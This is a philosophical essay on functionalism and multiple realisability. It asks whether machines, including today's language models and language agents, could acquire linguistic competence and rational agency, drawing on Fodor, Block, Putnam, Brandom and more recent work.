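# Multiple realisability, functionalism and whether machines could acquire language and reason

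## Functionalism, multiple realisability and what it is to use language

Functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state, such as a pain, a belief or a desire, belongs to its kind because of what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it interacts with other mental states. Whether it consists of nerve cells or something else makes no difference to which kind it belongs to. Philosophers developed the view from the 1960s onwards with the digital computer very much in mind, and it has figured ever since in arguments over whether a machine could think. A narrower dispute is about whether a machine could come to use sentences with an understanding of what they mean, and to believe and act for reasons. Functionalism seems to bear on that question too, though how far it settles the matter depends on what exactly functionalists claim.

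### Roles and realisers

The American philosopher Robert Brandom (2007) uses valves as a simple illustration in *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*. Hydraulic systems, hearts and some electronic circuits all have valves. Every valve is a physical object, and it works as a valve only because of its physical properties. Yet a flap of heart tissue and a brass disc in a pipe may have no physical properties in common except those they also share with countless things that are not valves. They are both valves because they fill the same *functional role*, the part a thing plays in the causal workings of a larger system. The tissue and the disc are *realisers* of that role, the physical items that fill it in a particular case. Brandom sees a middle way here between the older positions of materialism and dualism. He agrees with materialists that only physical objects are valves, and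 with dualists that being a valve is not a physical property.

Functionalists treat mental states in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude theory of pain as an example. On this theory, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, unless a stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. Perhaps the firing of certain nerve fibres fills this role in humans. If a silicon-based state fills it in a Martian, the Martian is also in pain. *Multiple realisability* is the thesis that one mental state or ability can have different realisers in different systems.

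### A vending machine with two states

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1981), in *The Mind-Body Problem*, an article for *Scientific American*, used a Coca-Cola machine to make the idea exact. A Coke costs 10 cents, and the machine takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins. It has two internal states, S1 and S2. A *machine table* specifies, for each combination of state and input, what comes out and which state the machine goes into next:

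| Coin | Machine in S1 | Machine in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | Nothing comes out; go to S2 | A Coke comes out; go to S1 |
| 10 cents | A Coke comes out; stay in S1 | A Coke and 5 cents come out; go to S1 |

Suppose the machine is in S1 and a customer puts in 5 cents. The machine dispenses nothing and moves to S2. Another 5 cents gets the customer a Coke and returns the machine to S1, while 10 cents would have got a Coke and change. The table contains only transitions, and the specification of each state includes the other. It doesn't describe S2 as the state of having received half the price, although that is a natural interpretation.

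Fodor contrasts this machine with a simpler one that has a single state and releases a Coke for every 10-cent coin. Behaviourists, who wanted to explain conduct by dispositions to respond to stimuli, could describe the simpler machine completely but not the two-state machine, because the effect of a 5-cent coin depends on the two-state machine's current state. Functionalists think that the effects of mental states always depend on other mental states in a similar way. For example, whether the belief that it is raining leads someone to fetch an umbrella depends on whether she wants to stay dry.

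Nothing in the table mentions materials. Ned Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, gives a recipe for turning a table into a definition, using a device that reports whether it has counted an odd or an even number of inputs. For the Coke machine the recipe yields:

> *x* is in S1 if and only if ∃P ∃Q [ (P, 5¢) → (nothing, Q) & (P, 10¢) → (Coke, P) & (Q, 5¢) → (Coke, P) & (Q, 10¢) → (Coke and 5¢, P) & *x* is in P ]

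Here "∃P" means "there is a state P", and the first clause means that anything in P that receives a 5-cent coin gives out nothing and goes into Q. The names S1 and S2 no longer appear on the right-hand side, so any pair of states can serve as P and Q as long as the four transitions hold.

Two quite different devices could therefore satisfy the table. One has a hinged arm that rests either up or down. When the arm is up, a 5-cent coin knocks it down and drops into the cash box. When the arm is down, a 5-cent coin hits a catch that releases a bottle and resets the arm. A 10-cent coin has its own chute and always releases a bottle; if the arm is down, the coin also resets it and releases 5 cents in change. In the other device, a sensor identifies each coin, a circuit holds a low or high voltage, and a chip drives the motors that release the bottles and change. S1 is the arm being up in the first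 device and the voltage being low in the second. A customer could not tell the devices apart by inserting coins. Fodor even allows a Coke machine made of ectoplasm, if there is such a thing and it has the right causal powers.

Without some limit on what counts as a realiser, almost anything would count. Block imagines shouting "one" twice at a bucket of water. An observer could pair the condition of the water at the first shout with S1 of his counting device and its condition at the second with S2, and could pair the heat the water gives off with the device's answers. By these pairings alone, the bucket would realise the device. But Block says the bucket does not conform to the table in cases that did not arise. If something is truly a realiser of S1, a different input *would have* led to the output and next state that the table gives for it. This requirement matters much more for speech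 than for a soft-drink machine, since a run of sensible answers shows only how a system responded to the questions someone happened to ask.

### Against identifying mental kinds with brain kinds

Hilary Putnam brought multiple realisability into the philosophy of mind in papers of the 1960s, arguing against the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. Mammals, reptiles, birds and molluscs have brains that are built very differently. If an octopus can feel pain, an identity theorist has to find a single kind of physical state that is present in all these creatures when they are in pain and at no other time, and do the same for every other mental state they share. Putnam thought this an extremely ambitious hypothesis, which a single counterexample would refute. He also asked why anyone should rule out in advance that a robot, or an alien with a different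 chemistry, could share our psychological states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that mental states are states in a machine table which, unlike the Coke machine's, gives probabilities rather than certainties for each transition.

Fodor generalised the argument in a 1974 paper on the "special sciences", meaning every science above physics. On the standard account, reducing psychology to physics requires bridge laws, which pair each psychological kind with a physical kind. But if pain has many realisers, the physical half of the law becomes a list of alternatives, such as a neural state or a silicon state, and the list is possibly endless. Fodor denied that such a list picks out a physical kind, so a statement linking pain to it is not a law.

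Functionalism does not require anything non-physical. In *What Is Functionalism?*, a longer essay with the same title, Block (2007) notes that most functionalists accept that each particular pain is a physical state or event, but deny that anything physical makes them all pains.

Both arguments have been challenged. Some critics reply to Putnam that neuroscientists regularly generalise from one species to another, which would be surprising if brains realised the same functions in wildly different ways. Others reply to Fodor that temperature is slightly different in a gas and in a solid, yet nobody concludes that physics cannot explain it. Pain might likewise reduce separately in each kind of creature. David Lewis held a similar view. As Block reports him, the word "pain" picks out a brain state in us and might pick out a circuit state in a robot. These disputes have limited bearing on the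 question about machines. Lewis and Fodor disagree over whether psychology reduces to physics, but both allow that a robot could have the mental state. The evidence from neuroscience concerns how varied animal brains are, and it leaves open whether something other than a brain could fill the same roles.

### What a language user can do

A Coke machine has functionally defined states but no mind, so such states cannot be enough for a mind. Fodor considers two things that might be missing. One is the felt quality of experience. He thinks this is a serious problem for functionalism, because it seems possible that two people's states have the same causes and effects while red things look to one of them the way green things look to the other. The other is content. A belief that Galileo was Italian is about Galileo and is true or false, whereas a mousetrap, which also has a functional definition,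 expresses no proposition. Fodor is much more hopeful about content, and Brandom agrees that functionalism does better with *sapience*, the having of states such as belief, than with *sentience*, which covers pains and sensations of red. Using language and reasoning belong with sapience, where functionalism is more promising, but deciding whether a machine could do them still requires some account of what gives a state or a sentence its content.

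On Brandom's account, someone who claims that the bakery is closed on Mondays takes on a commitment that is related to others. The claim implies that a trip there on Monday will be wasted. A notice on the door would be a reason to believe it, and having bought bread there last Monday would be a reason to doubt it. These relations make up the sentence's *inferential role*. A speaker understands the claim to the extent that she can tell, in practice, what follows from it, what it follows from and what it rules out. Understanding comes in degrees, and she need not know all the claim's consequences. But on Brandom's view, a speaker who has no idea how the claim bears on anything else attaches no meaning to it, even if she pronounces the words well. *Linguistic competence* is therefore the ability to use and respond to sentences as meaningful, which includes knowing what follows from them.

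*Rational agency* is the ability to form and revise beliefs, and to act, for reasons. Brandom ties it closely to linguistic competence. If grasping a claim means knowing how accepting it would change one's other commitments, then revising beliefs for reasons is already part of using a language. He also holds that we are entitled to say that something "believes that" such-and-such because it is capable of an *autonomous discursive practice*, a language practice that one could engage in while engaging in no other. English would qualify, but a programming language would not, since he remarks that we cannot make sense of a community that speaks only Fortran. The tie between rational agency and language can be doubted, because a dog that digs where it watched its owner bury a bone seems to act for a reason without having any language. Brandom's argument applies more clearly to revising beliefs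 than to acting.

### The Turing test

If sapience consists in using a language, we can look for it by holding a conversation. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a suitably programmed digital computer could answer an interrogator's questions well enough to pass for a human being. Brandom accepts this test, which he calls a talking test. He sees no point in denying that something really talks if nobody can tell it from other speakers, however long the conversation and however wide its range of topics. He can accept the test without accepting the theory that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules, which he regards as controversial and badly in need of support.

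The test is not a perfect fit with functionalism, because functionalists care about the organisation behind behaviour and an interrogator sees only the behaviour. Block made this point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that looks up each input in a huge store of possible conversations and copies out the reply. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reply that present-day language models are not literally like this, because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training material and can memorise only a limited amount of it. They also report that the models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. That is remarkable, but Brandom's criterion is a conversation of any length on any subject, and a short test is at best a sample of such a conversation. A system's *performance* on a test is evidence of its underlying *competence*, but further evidence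 can overturn the conclusion we draw from it.

### What an ability is, and how a system comes to have it

What an ability consists in is a separate question from how a system could come to have it. The table for the Coke machine defines what it is for a device to be in S1, but does not specify how to build one, or even whether to use levers or circuits. Similarly, a functionalist can describe the roles that beliefs and claims play in a speaker, and can conclude that nothing about silicon prevents it from filling them. It does not follow that there is any way to produce a machine in which silicon fills those roles. Conversely, people can have a method that works without a theory of what it produces, as parents did for millennia when they taught their children to speak.

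Functionalism is a view about what an ability consists in, but much of the disagreement over talking machines is about how they could acquire language. Classical research in artificial intelligence aimed to find a set of rules that somebody could write down as a program and that would make any machine running it a language user. Training is a different way of trying to give a machine language.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get their abilities by training. As Millière and Buckner describe it, developers start with an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. The network receives a stretch of text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", a trained model might give the highest probability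 to "be". During training, an algorithm measures the error against the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this on a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting base model continues a text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further, typically on selected examples of prompts with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it comes to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

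Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for an inference critics often make, that a system trained to predict the next token does nothing but predict tokens. This inference leaves out the later rounds of training and treats the objective that shaped the system as a complete description of its abilities. Inferring real competence from fluent output is no safer. Models sometimes succeed on a standard test and then fail when an experimenter makes a trivial change to the problems, which suggests that they had relied on some superficial regularity in the originals. Millière and Buckner therefore recommend experiments with new material and direct study of the mechanisms inside the trained network.

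## From multiple realisability to machines that could speak

Functionalists have a reason for thinking that machines could use language which does not depend on how well any existing machine performs. It takes four steps:

1. Being able to use language consists in having internal states that fill certain causal roles.
2. Anything with the right causal organisation has states that fill those roles, whatever its material.
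3. Some machine could have that causal organisation.
4. Therefore, some machine could be able to use language.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Step 1 applies functionalism to linguistic competence, and step 2 mostly spells out what functionalists mean by a role. Step 3 is a claim about what engineers could get silicon or some other material to do, and a functionalist might deny it. She might think, for instance, that only living cells can sustain the necessary organisation at the necessary speed. In that case all speakers would be animals, even though the definition of speaking doesn't mention animals.

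Multiple realisability doesn't supply step 3, because it leaves open which realisers an ability can have. Suppose that people and octopuses both feel pain and that their brains differ as much as Putnam thought. Pain then has at least two realisers, but both are made of nerve cells, so we can't infer whether transistors could realise it too. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, quote a comparison from Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation. Catching mice and lifting corks out of bottles are both multiply realisable, but only by mechanisms that can physically handle mice or corks. A mousetrap can be made of wood or steel, but not of a liquid. Brains provide even less evidence about language, because only humans talk in the full sense and we have no other talking species to compare them with.

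If we broadened multiple realisability to include computers among the possible realisers of linguistic competence, step 3 would follow, but only because the thesis would already assume it. Anyone who doubts that a machine could speak will doubt the broader thesis for the same reason.

### Is speaking a kind of computing?

A better argument for step 3 starts from the idea that thinking is computation. A word processor runs on many kinds of hardware. If speaking a language is also running a program, then a computer with enough memory and speed could run it. Polger and Shapiro suspect that the computational view of thinking is a large part of why most philosophers still accept multiple realisability after fifty years of objections, but they don't think it adequately supports multiple realisability.

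The inference requires that cognition *is* computation, not just that we can model it on a computer. As Polger and Shapiro point out, we can also describe digestion as a function from undigested food to digested food, but that doesn't make the stomach a computer. They also find an ambiguity in the claim that computation is abstract. A Turing machine with an infinite tape is a mathematical object, and no physical thing is identical with it. A physical computer is abstract only in the sense that our description of it leaves out some details. Physicists also leave out details when they describe a ball rolling down a slope, and this doesn't imply that rolling is multiply realisable. The range of materials that could make up a given physical computer depends on what its parts have to do, and for some computers that range may be narrow.

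Piccinini replies by defining computation as the processing of *medium-independent* vehicles, such as patterns of voltage or nerve impulses, where only differences along some dimension matter and the material does not. On this definition, every computation has many possible realisers. Polger and Shapiro object that he explains medium independence in terms of multiple realisability, which makes the argument from computation to multiple realisability circular.

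I think nobody should now infer step 3 directly from the word "computation". This does not show that step 3 is false, and language is a more favourable case for it than digestion. A simulated adding machine does add, although a simulated stomach digests no food. A sentence is the same sentence in ink, in sound or in electrical pulses, so the inputs and outputs of a conversation do not limit what a speaker can be made of in the way that mice limit what a mousetrap can be made of. It is harder to say how much of what happens between input and output belongs to the role.

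### Roles defined by behaviour alone

The least demanding answer is that to be a competent speaker is to respond as one would, by whatever mechanism. Step 3 is then easy to defend, because a very long list of responses would in principle be enough.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses his lookup machine to show what is wrong with this answer. In his thought experiment, the conversation has a maximum length, say an hour, so only finitely many typed conversations are possible. A huge team of programmers writes down every one in which the second party's contributions are sensible, and loads them into a machine. An interrogator types a sentence. The machine searches for the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and types out its next line. When the interrogator types something else, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so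 on until the hour is up.

Nobody could build this machine. Even if an interrogator had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, the machine would need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, replies ready for the tenth question. But the argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle. It would converse as well as a person, yet Block thinks it plainly has no intelligence of its own. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*.

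The lookup machine is a stronger case than Block's bucket of water, because it would have given sensible answers to other questions as well. But it has no state that functions as a belief. If a woman believes that the bakery is closed on Mondays, that one state explains why she stays at home on Monday, warns a neighbour and is puzzled to see the lights on. In the lookup machine, every reply about the bakery is a separate entry. The machine would still reply sensibly if the interrogator announced that the bakery had changed its hours, because the programmers have provided for that. But if somebody altered one entry by hand, the others would stay the same.

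A functionalist can therefore agree with Block about the lookup machine, provided she includes the relations among internal states in the functional role. But the more internal organisation she requires in step 1, the more a machine must have to satisfy step 3.

### Everyday psychology or cognitive science

Functionalists disagree about where the description of that internal organisation should come from. *Analytic functionalists* take it from everyday psychology, the commonplaces we all use to make sense of each other. One is that people generally do what would get them what they want if their beliefs were true. Another is that they tend to believe what they see and draw the more obvious conclusions from it. David Lewis proposed collecting these platitudes, replacing each mental term with a variable, and looking for the states that make the resulting sentence true, much as in Block's recipe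 for the Coke machine. *Psychofunctionalists* take the description from an empirical theory of human cognition, which might cover things the platitudes leave out, such as how memories fade, how many things people can attend to at once and which mistakes they make when hurried.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply several theories of belief and desire to *language agents*, programs that surround a language model with a system for storing observations and making plans. Their main example is a set of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written backstory and records what it observes as English sentences in a file called a memory stream. The language model, a version of GPT-3.5, rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions from the memories and writes a plan for the day, which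 the agent can revise as events unfold. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its preparations.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that such an agent believes something when a sentence to that effect is in its memory stream, and desires something when the stream records that desire. They argue that on Lewis's version of functionalism the agents qualify more or less directly as having beliefs and desires, because their designers made the stored sentences work the way beliefs and desires do according to the platitudes. A psychofunctionalist may disagree, because the agents' internal workings differ so much from those of human beings. If, for example, on the best theory of human memory, we partly reconstruct an event each time we recall it, then a file that returns the same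 sentence every time does not fill the role of memory.

I think the case on Lewis's side is good, but it needs more support than it seems to, because the programmers could have labelled any file "beliefs". A stored sentence has the role of a belief only if the language model uses it as a speaker would use a belief, drawing on it when it is relevant and dropping what conflicts with it. Planning one party is some evidence of that, but the evidence would be weaker if a small change in the wording of a memory made the agent behave as though it had never had the memory. So even on the easier of the two theories, someone has to check how the agent behaves in a wide range of cases.

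In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block calls a theory *liberal* if it ascribes mental states to things that do not have them. The opposite fault is *chauvinism*, denying mental states to a creature merely because it is built differently from us. Critics have long accused psychofunctionalism of chauvinism. A theory detailed enough to exclude the agents in Smallville could easily exclude a Martian who talks perfectly well.

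Pruss (2025), in *Octopuses, aliens, squirrels and AI*, turns this difficulty into a tentative argument for dualism. Octopuses and squirrels are conscious, and technologically advanced aliens would be too, but he assumes that current language models are not. He thinks a functionalism broad enough to count the octopuses, squirrels and aliens as conscious would also count language models, since their general intelligence is probably more sophisticated than a squirrel's. But a functionalist could judge consciousness by roles such as guarding an injured limb, which a squirrel fills and a chatbot doesn't, rather than by general intelligence. This reply is much less help to someone who wants to deny that language models use language, because the relevant roles are then those of claims and inferences, and the comparison with squirrels no longer applies.

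The right grain seems to me to depend on the ability in question. A psychologist would want to know how the memory of a woman who never forgot anything worked, but no one would say that she couldn't speak English. The rate at which her memories fade has no bearing on whether she knows what follows from a sentence, so it is not part of linguistic competence. The platitudes are closer to what is needed, although a careful theory of competence would have to cover inference in much more detail.

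### Coarse minds and fine brains

The choice of grain also affects the evidence for multiple realisability. Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, complain that philosophers use a broad criterion for psychological states and a narrow one for brain states. Philosophers count a person and an octopus as both "in pain", although their pains may have little in common beyond a tendency to make them withdraw from something harmful, but they count the two brains as different because of small physical differences. If we describe minds coarsely and brains finely, we will find one mental state with many realisers.

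Bechtel and Mundale call the philosopher's notion of a brain state, an exact physical and chemical condition, something of a fiction. Neuroscientists usually count activity in the same part of the brain as the same brain state, and they identify the parts partly by what they do and by comparing species. For example, they study vision in macaques to understand vision in people. Bechtel and Mundale argue that if we describe both mind and brain coarsely, the same mental state goes with the same brain state across species, and that if we describe both finely, the mental states differ across species too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates the second possibility with a case from the philosopher Mark Couch. Octopus and primate eyes have different pigments and retinas, and they focus light differently. As a result, they respond to different stimuli and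 at different speeds, so they do not have exactly the same function.

Even computers are a less clear case of multiple realisability than one would expect. In *Computation and Multiple Realizability*, Miłkowski compares two IBM machines, the 709, which used vacuum tubes, and its successor the 7090, which used transistors. They had the same logical diagram and could run the same FORTRAN programs, so they look like one computer with two realisers. But the 709 was six times slower, and psychologists who want to know which algorithm people are using treat reaction times as evidence, so by their standards the two machines differ in function. If we ignore speed, Miłkowski sees no principled reason to insist on the difference between tubes and transistors, any more than on the difference between a corkscrew with four threads and one with five. He prefers to say that computation is *substrate neutral*,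 meaning that it depends on how the parts are organised and not on what they are made of. This claim is close to step 2 and doesn't require counting realisers.

Critics of Bechtel and Mundale have attacked their choice of evidence. Sungsu Kim, in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, argues that homologous features of brains, which different species have inherited from a common ancestor, are the wrong evidence to use. We would expect those features to be alike whether or not a psychological state could have other realisers. The useful evidence would come from features that evolved separately. Similarities between macaques and people reveal very little about computers, which share no ancestor with brains. Bechtel and Mundale suitably limit their own conclusion, saying only that cases of multiple realisation are unlikely "at least within organic life forms".

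In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro put a more general dilemma to defenders of multiple realisation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, two corkscrews that differ only in being steel and aluminium are not different realisers, because the difference doesn't affect how they pull corks. If two things do differ in the properties that matter to their function, they share few laws beyond trivial ones, such as that all mousetraps catch mice, so there is little reason to put them in the same functional kind.

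The same reasoning applies to a brain and a computer that can both carry on a conversation. If they share the properties that matter for using language, Shapiro would deny that they are two realisers, but the computer would still be using language. So someone could reject multiple realisation altogether and still accept that machines can talk. If they differ in those properties, Shapiro has grounds for saying that they have different abilities which we call by the same name, and this would be a real objection to the claim that the machine uses language.

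The success of Shapiro's objection depends on whether there are interesting generalisations about speakers and believers that hold whatever is inside them. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn thought there were. In his example, a pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, hurries to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. We can predict with great confidence that the next digit will be 1. The prediction rests on what she saw, what she knows and what she wants, and she could have come to know the emergency number in countless physically different ways. If the same considerations let us predict what a machine will do, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones, then we can say more about people and machines than that both can hold a conversation, and Shapiro's objection loses much of its force.

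### Do neural networks settle it?

When Putnam wrote about robots with minds, there were none to examine. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that trained neural networks are now the most plausible artificial realisers of human cognitive abilities so far. They point out that networks predict human neural responses in several domains. Researchers have also reconstructed parse trees, diagrams of how a sentence's parts fit together, from the internal states of language models. These states seem to play a causal part in the models' grammatical behaviour.

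One of McGrath and Russin's two replies to Bechtel and Mundale concerns grain. It is reasonable to say that a macaque and a person share a brain area, but to say the same of a person and an artificial network, we would have to define the area purely by its function. A "prefrontal cortex" would then be anything that plays a certain part in controlling thought and action, and it could be made of silicon. The identity theorist could still say that mental states are brain states, but only because "brain state" would now mean what Putnam meant by a functional state. I find this convincing, and if anything it makes step 3 easier to defend.

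McGrath and Russin's other reply concerns method. They read Bechtel and Mundale as arguing that mental states do not have many realisers, because if they did, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology, and it plainly is relevant. McGrath and Russin deny that multiple realisability would make neuroscience irrelevant. Chess is multiply realised, since people play it with wooden pieces, on screens or with coconuts in the sand. Yet someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game could still learn a good deal from noticing that all the pieces in the front row have the same shape. In the same way, we can learn about the mind from one particular brain or network, even if minds could have many other realisers.

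In *Aliens, Octopuses, and Robots, Again*, Polger and Shapiro deny that language models oblige us to accept multiple realisability. Theorists in the late 1960s expected machines with impressive verbal abilities, and expected them sooner than they arrived. They therefore set a *holistic* requirement that went beyond verbal behaviour: a system has cognitive states only if it satisfies a psychological theory as a whole. Polger and Shapiro argue that language models do not yet do so.

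The history is a fair answer to the suspicion that sceptics invented new requirements after machines had met the old ones, but it has no bearing on whether machines meet the requirements. That depends on which theory they have to satisfy as a whole. If the theory includes hunger and tiredness, language models obviously fail, but that tells us little about whether they can use language. If it includes only what a speaker needs, we have to ask about belief, memory and inference. On memory, at least, the agents in Smallville have something that a bare language model lacks.

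McGrath and Russin concede that showing conclusively that any particular network realises a human ability would take a more detailed technical and philosophical discussion than they offer. They are right to be cautious, because a network's states could help us predict activity in a brain without having the same role as that activity, just as a barometer helps us predict rain. So Polger and Shapiro are entitled to say that nothing yet forces us to accept multiple realisability. But they have not shown that step 3 is false, and by saying "yet" they allow that a later system might satisfy the theory.

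### An argument without functionalism

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that most of this is unnecessary. They defend the "Whole Hog Thesis" that ChatGPT and similar systems are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and plans, and they argue for it from only two premises. The *Observation Premise* is that language models understand our questions and answer them. For example, ChatGPT answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The *Holistic Network Premise* is that mental features are connected. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and anything that reliably gives correct answers on a subject knows, and therefore believes, things about it. Answering is also an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that if we grant that ChatGPT answered the question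 about France, we must also grant that it has a mind.

Cappelen and Dever deny that this is a crude functionalism that moves from behaviour straight to mental states. They claim only that behaviour is strong evidence of understanding, not that it *constitutes* understanding, and they allow that something could be functionally just like us without having a mind. So Block's lookup machine does not trouble them. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we have good evidence that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility that he is innocent does not weaken it. Likewise, Block's machine shows only that intelligent conversation could mislead us, a possibility we already knew about.

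If they are right, some machine does use language, so we don't need the first three steps of the functionalist argument to show that one could. They would still not have told us what makes the machine a speaker, which functionalists do try to explain.

Cappelen and Dever share with Polger and Shapiro the holist premise that cognitive states come in networks. Polger and Shapiro find large parts of the network missing in language models and conclude that the models are not cognitive systems. Cappelen and Dever start from one part that they think is obviously present and infer the rest. Since both arguments assume holism, which one is right depends on whether we should be more confident that the model understood the question about France or that it lacks, say, goals.

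Cappelen and Dever argue that we should be more confident that language models understand us, because people are extremely good at detecting minds, with a reliability they put well above 99 per cent. We rarely mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine, and even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, did not fool people for long. So when a great many people talk to a language model and judge that it understands them, we should believe them unless someone produces evidence against it. Cappelen and Dever think the burden is on the sceptic to name a feature that we have and language models lack, and to show that minds require it.

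I doubt that our record is as good a guide as this. We built it up among people, animals and household objects, where almost everything that talked was human. To the worry that we detect minds only by recognising people, Cappelen and Dever reply that we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. But novelists and screenwriters stipulate that those creatures have minds, so our success with them doesn't test whether we can tell a mind from a good imitation. The comparison with Jones has a similar weakness. If we learned that somebody had been going round the town putting knives into the hands of bystanders, the knife in Jones's hand would be much weaker evidence. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, which gives the models a strong tendency to produce the kind of sentences that people who understand produce. The models may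 still understand, because acquiring real competence might be the best way of producing such sentences. But the sentences are weaker evidence of understanding when they come from a language model than when they come from a stranger on a train.

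## Breaking language use into simpler abilities, and the objection from semantic access

One way to show that a machine could be organised as a speaker is to break the ability to speak into simpler abilities that machines already have, and to explain how to combine them. Such a demonstration would not rely on general claims about computation or on our impressions of a chatbot. Brandom examines this approach in the third chapter of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), originally a lecture on artificial intelligence. He doubts that the ability to speak can be broken down in this way, because speakers have to work out which of their beliefs a new piece of information affects, and he thinks that nothing without a language has the abilities this would require.

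### Long division

Brandom uses long division as his example of breaking an ability into simpler ones. A pupil who can multiply and subtract but has never divided could still divide 952 by 7 by following instructions. She starts with the 9 and multiplies 7 by 1, then by 2, stopping when the product is more than 9. Since 7 × 2 is 14, the first digit of the answer is 1. She subtracts 7 from 9, which leaves 2, and brings down the 5 to make 25. Now 7 × 3 is 21 and 7 × 4 is 28, so the next digit is 3. Subtracting 21 from 25 leaves 4, and bringing down the 2 makes 42, which is 7 × 6. The answer is 136. She also has to tell which of two numbers is bigger, but children can do that before they can divide.

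The pupil must also take the steps in order, keep track of where she is and let the result of one step determine the next. In *Elaborating Abilities*, the previous lecture in the series, Brandom (2007) describes these further abilities using machine tables. A device with several states, like the Coke machine, can follow instructions such as "if the product is too big, go back to the last one", because what has just happened can change its state. In the ideal case, a device can connect any stimulus it can detect with any response it can produce, group these connections into states in any way, and switch between the states on any signal. A complex ability is an *algorithmic elaboration* of simpler ones if a system with the simpler abilities needs only these powers to gain the complex one. An *algorithmic decomposition* breaks an ability down into simpler abilities combined by a rule that someone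 could state in advance.

People fall short of the ideal. Brandom can respond with delight to a baby's chortle and can recognise a disgusting smell, so in the ideal sense he can respond with delight to disgusting smells, though he does not claim that anyone could train him to. Computers come much closer, since a programmer can make any key trigger anything the computer can do.

Samuels and Scharp (2017), in *Analytic Pragmatism and Universal LX Vocabulary*, give an even simpler example. A pupil who can add any three single digits can perhaps add any two numbers by the usual method, because each column has at most two digits and a carried 1. So the pupil can do infinitely many different sums by repeating one limited ability.

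Some abilities probably cannot be broken down in this way. Brandom mentions wiggling his index finger, which he does not do by doing something else. He thinks only empirical research could show whether riding a bicycle or swimming can be broken down.

### The thesis of pragmatic AI

Brandom gives the name *pragmatic AI* to the claim that some set of abilities meets two conditions:

1. An algorithm can combine them into an autonomous discursive practice, such as speaking English.
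2. Something that does not engage in any autonomous discursive practice could have each of them.

Without the second condition, the claim would be trivial, because the set could contain just the ability to speak English and the algorithm could leave it unchanged. The condition is also needed because an ability can be sophisticated and still be "primitive" in Brandom's sense, which means only that the algorithm uses it without breaking it down. Recognising a witty remark could be primitive, and so could telling lyrical poetry from other kinds. It would be easy to write a short program for good conversation if one of its instructions could be to answer a witty remark with a wittier one.

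Brandom calls a decomposition *substantive* when it meets both conditions. Long division has one, because a person can learn to multiply or subtract without yet being able to divide. For language, each primitive ability would have to be one that some non-speaker could have, though no single non-speaker would need them all. Brandom notes in a paper in Amoretti, Penco and Pitto's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Bob Brandom's Recent Philosophy of Language* (2009) that pigeons and parrots can reliably respond to green things. They lack the concept *green*, because they do not know what follows from a thing's being green or what would be evidence for it. So responding to green things could be a primitive ability, and so could a pocket calculator's ability to multiply, but applying the concept *green* could not.

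Pragmatic AI avoids a well-known objection to classical AI, and it does not require that thinking consist in manipulating symbols. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that classical AI required programmers to turn all everyday practical know-how into explicit rules. A defender of pragmatic AI can treat some of that know-how as primitive. Recognising a face, for example, could count as a primitive ability even if nobody could state a rule for doing it. To refute pragmatic AI, a critic has to find an ability that every speaker must have and that has no substantive decomposition.

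Brandom describes pragmatic AI as a version of "AI-functionalism", but it is a stronger claim than functionalism. A functionalist could hold that speaking consists in having states with certain roles and also that no algorithm could produce those states from non-linguistic abilities. So if Brandom's objection succeeds, it counts against the idea that a computer could fill those roles by running a program, but not against functionalism itself.

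### The argument from belief updating

Brandom admits that he has no knock-down argument against pragmatic AI. The best candidate he can think of for an ability without a substantive decomposition is *belief updating*, adjusting one's other beliefs when one adds or drops a belief. We can set out his reasoning like this:

1. Anyone who uses a language must be able to update her beliefs.
2. To update her beliefs, she must ignore most of what she could take into account.
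3. Nobody can ignore what she is unable to attend to.
4. Much of what she must ignore is something that only a language user can attend to.
5. So only a language user can have the ability to ignore it.
6. No algorithm could produce this ability from abilities that non-speakers have.
7. So speaking has no substantive decomposition.

The requirement that speakers update their beliefs comes from Brandom's account of understanding in terms of inferential role. But Schaefer (2011), in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom’s Arguments*, points out that one could reject this account and still accept the argument. The argument requires only that speakers make assertions and treat some of them as reasons for others, and that whether something is a good reason depends on what else they believe.

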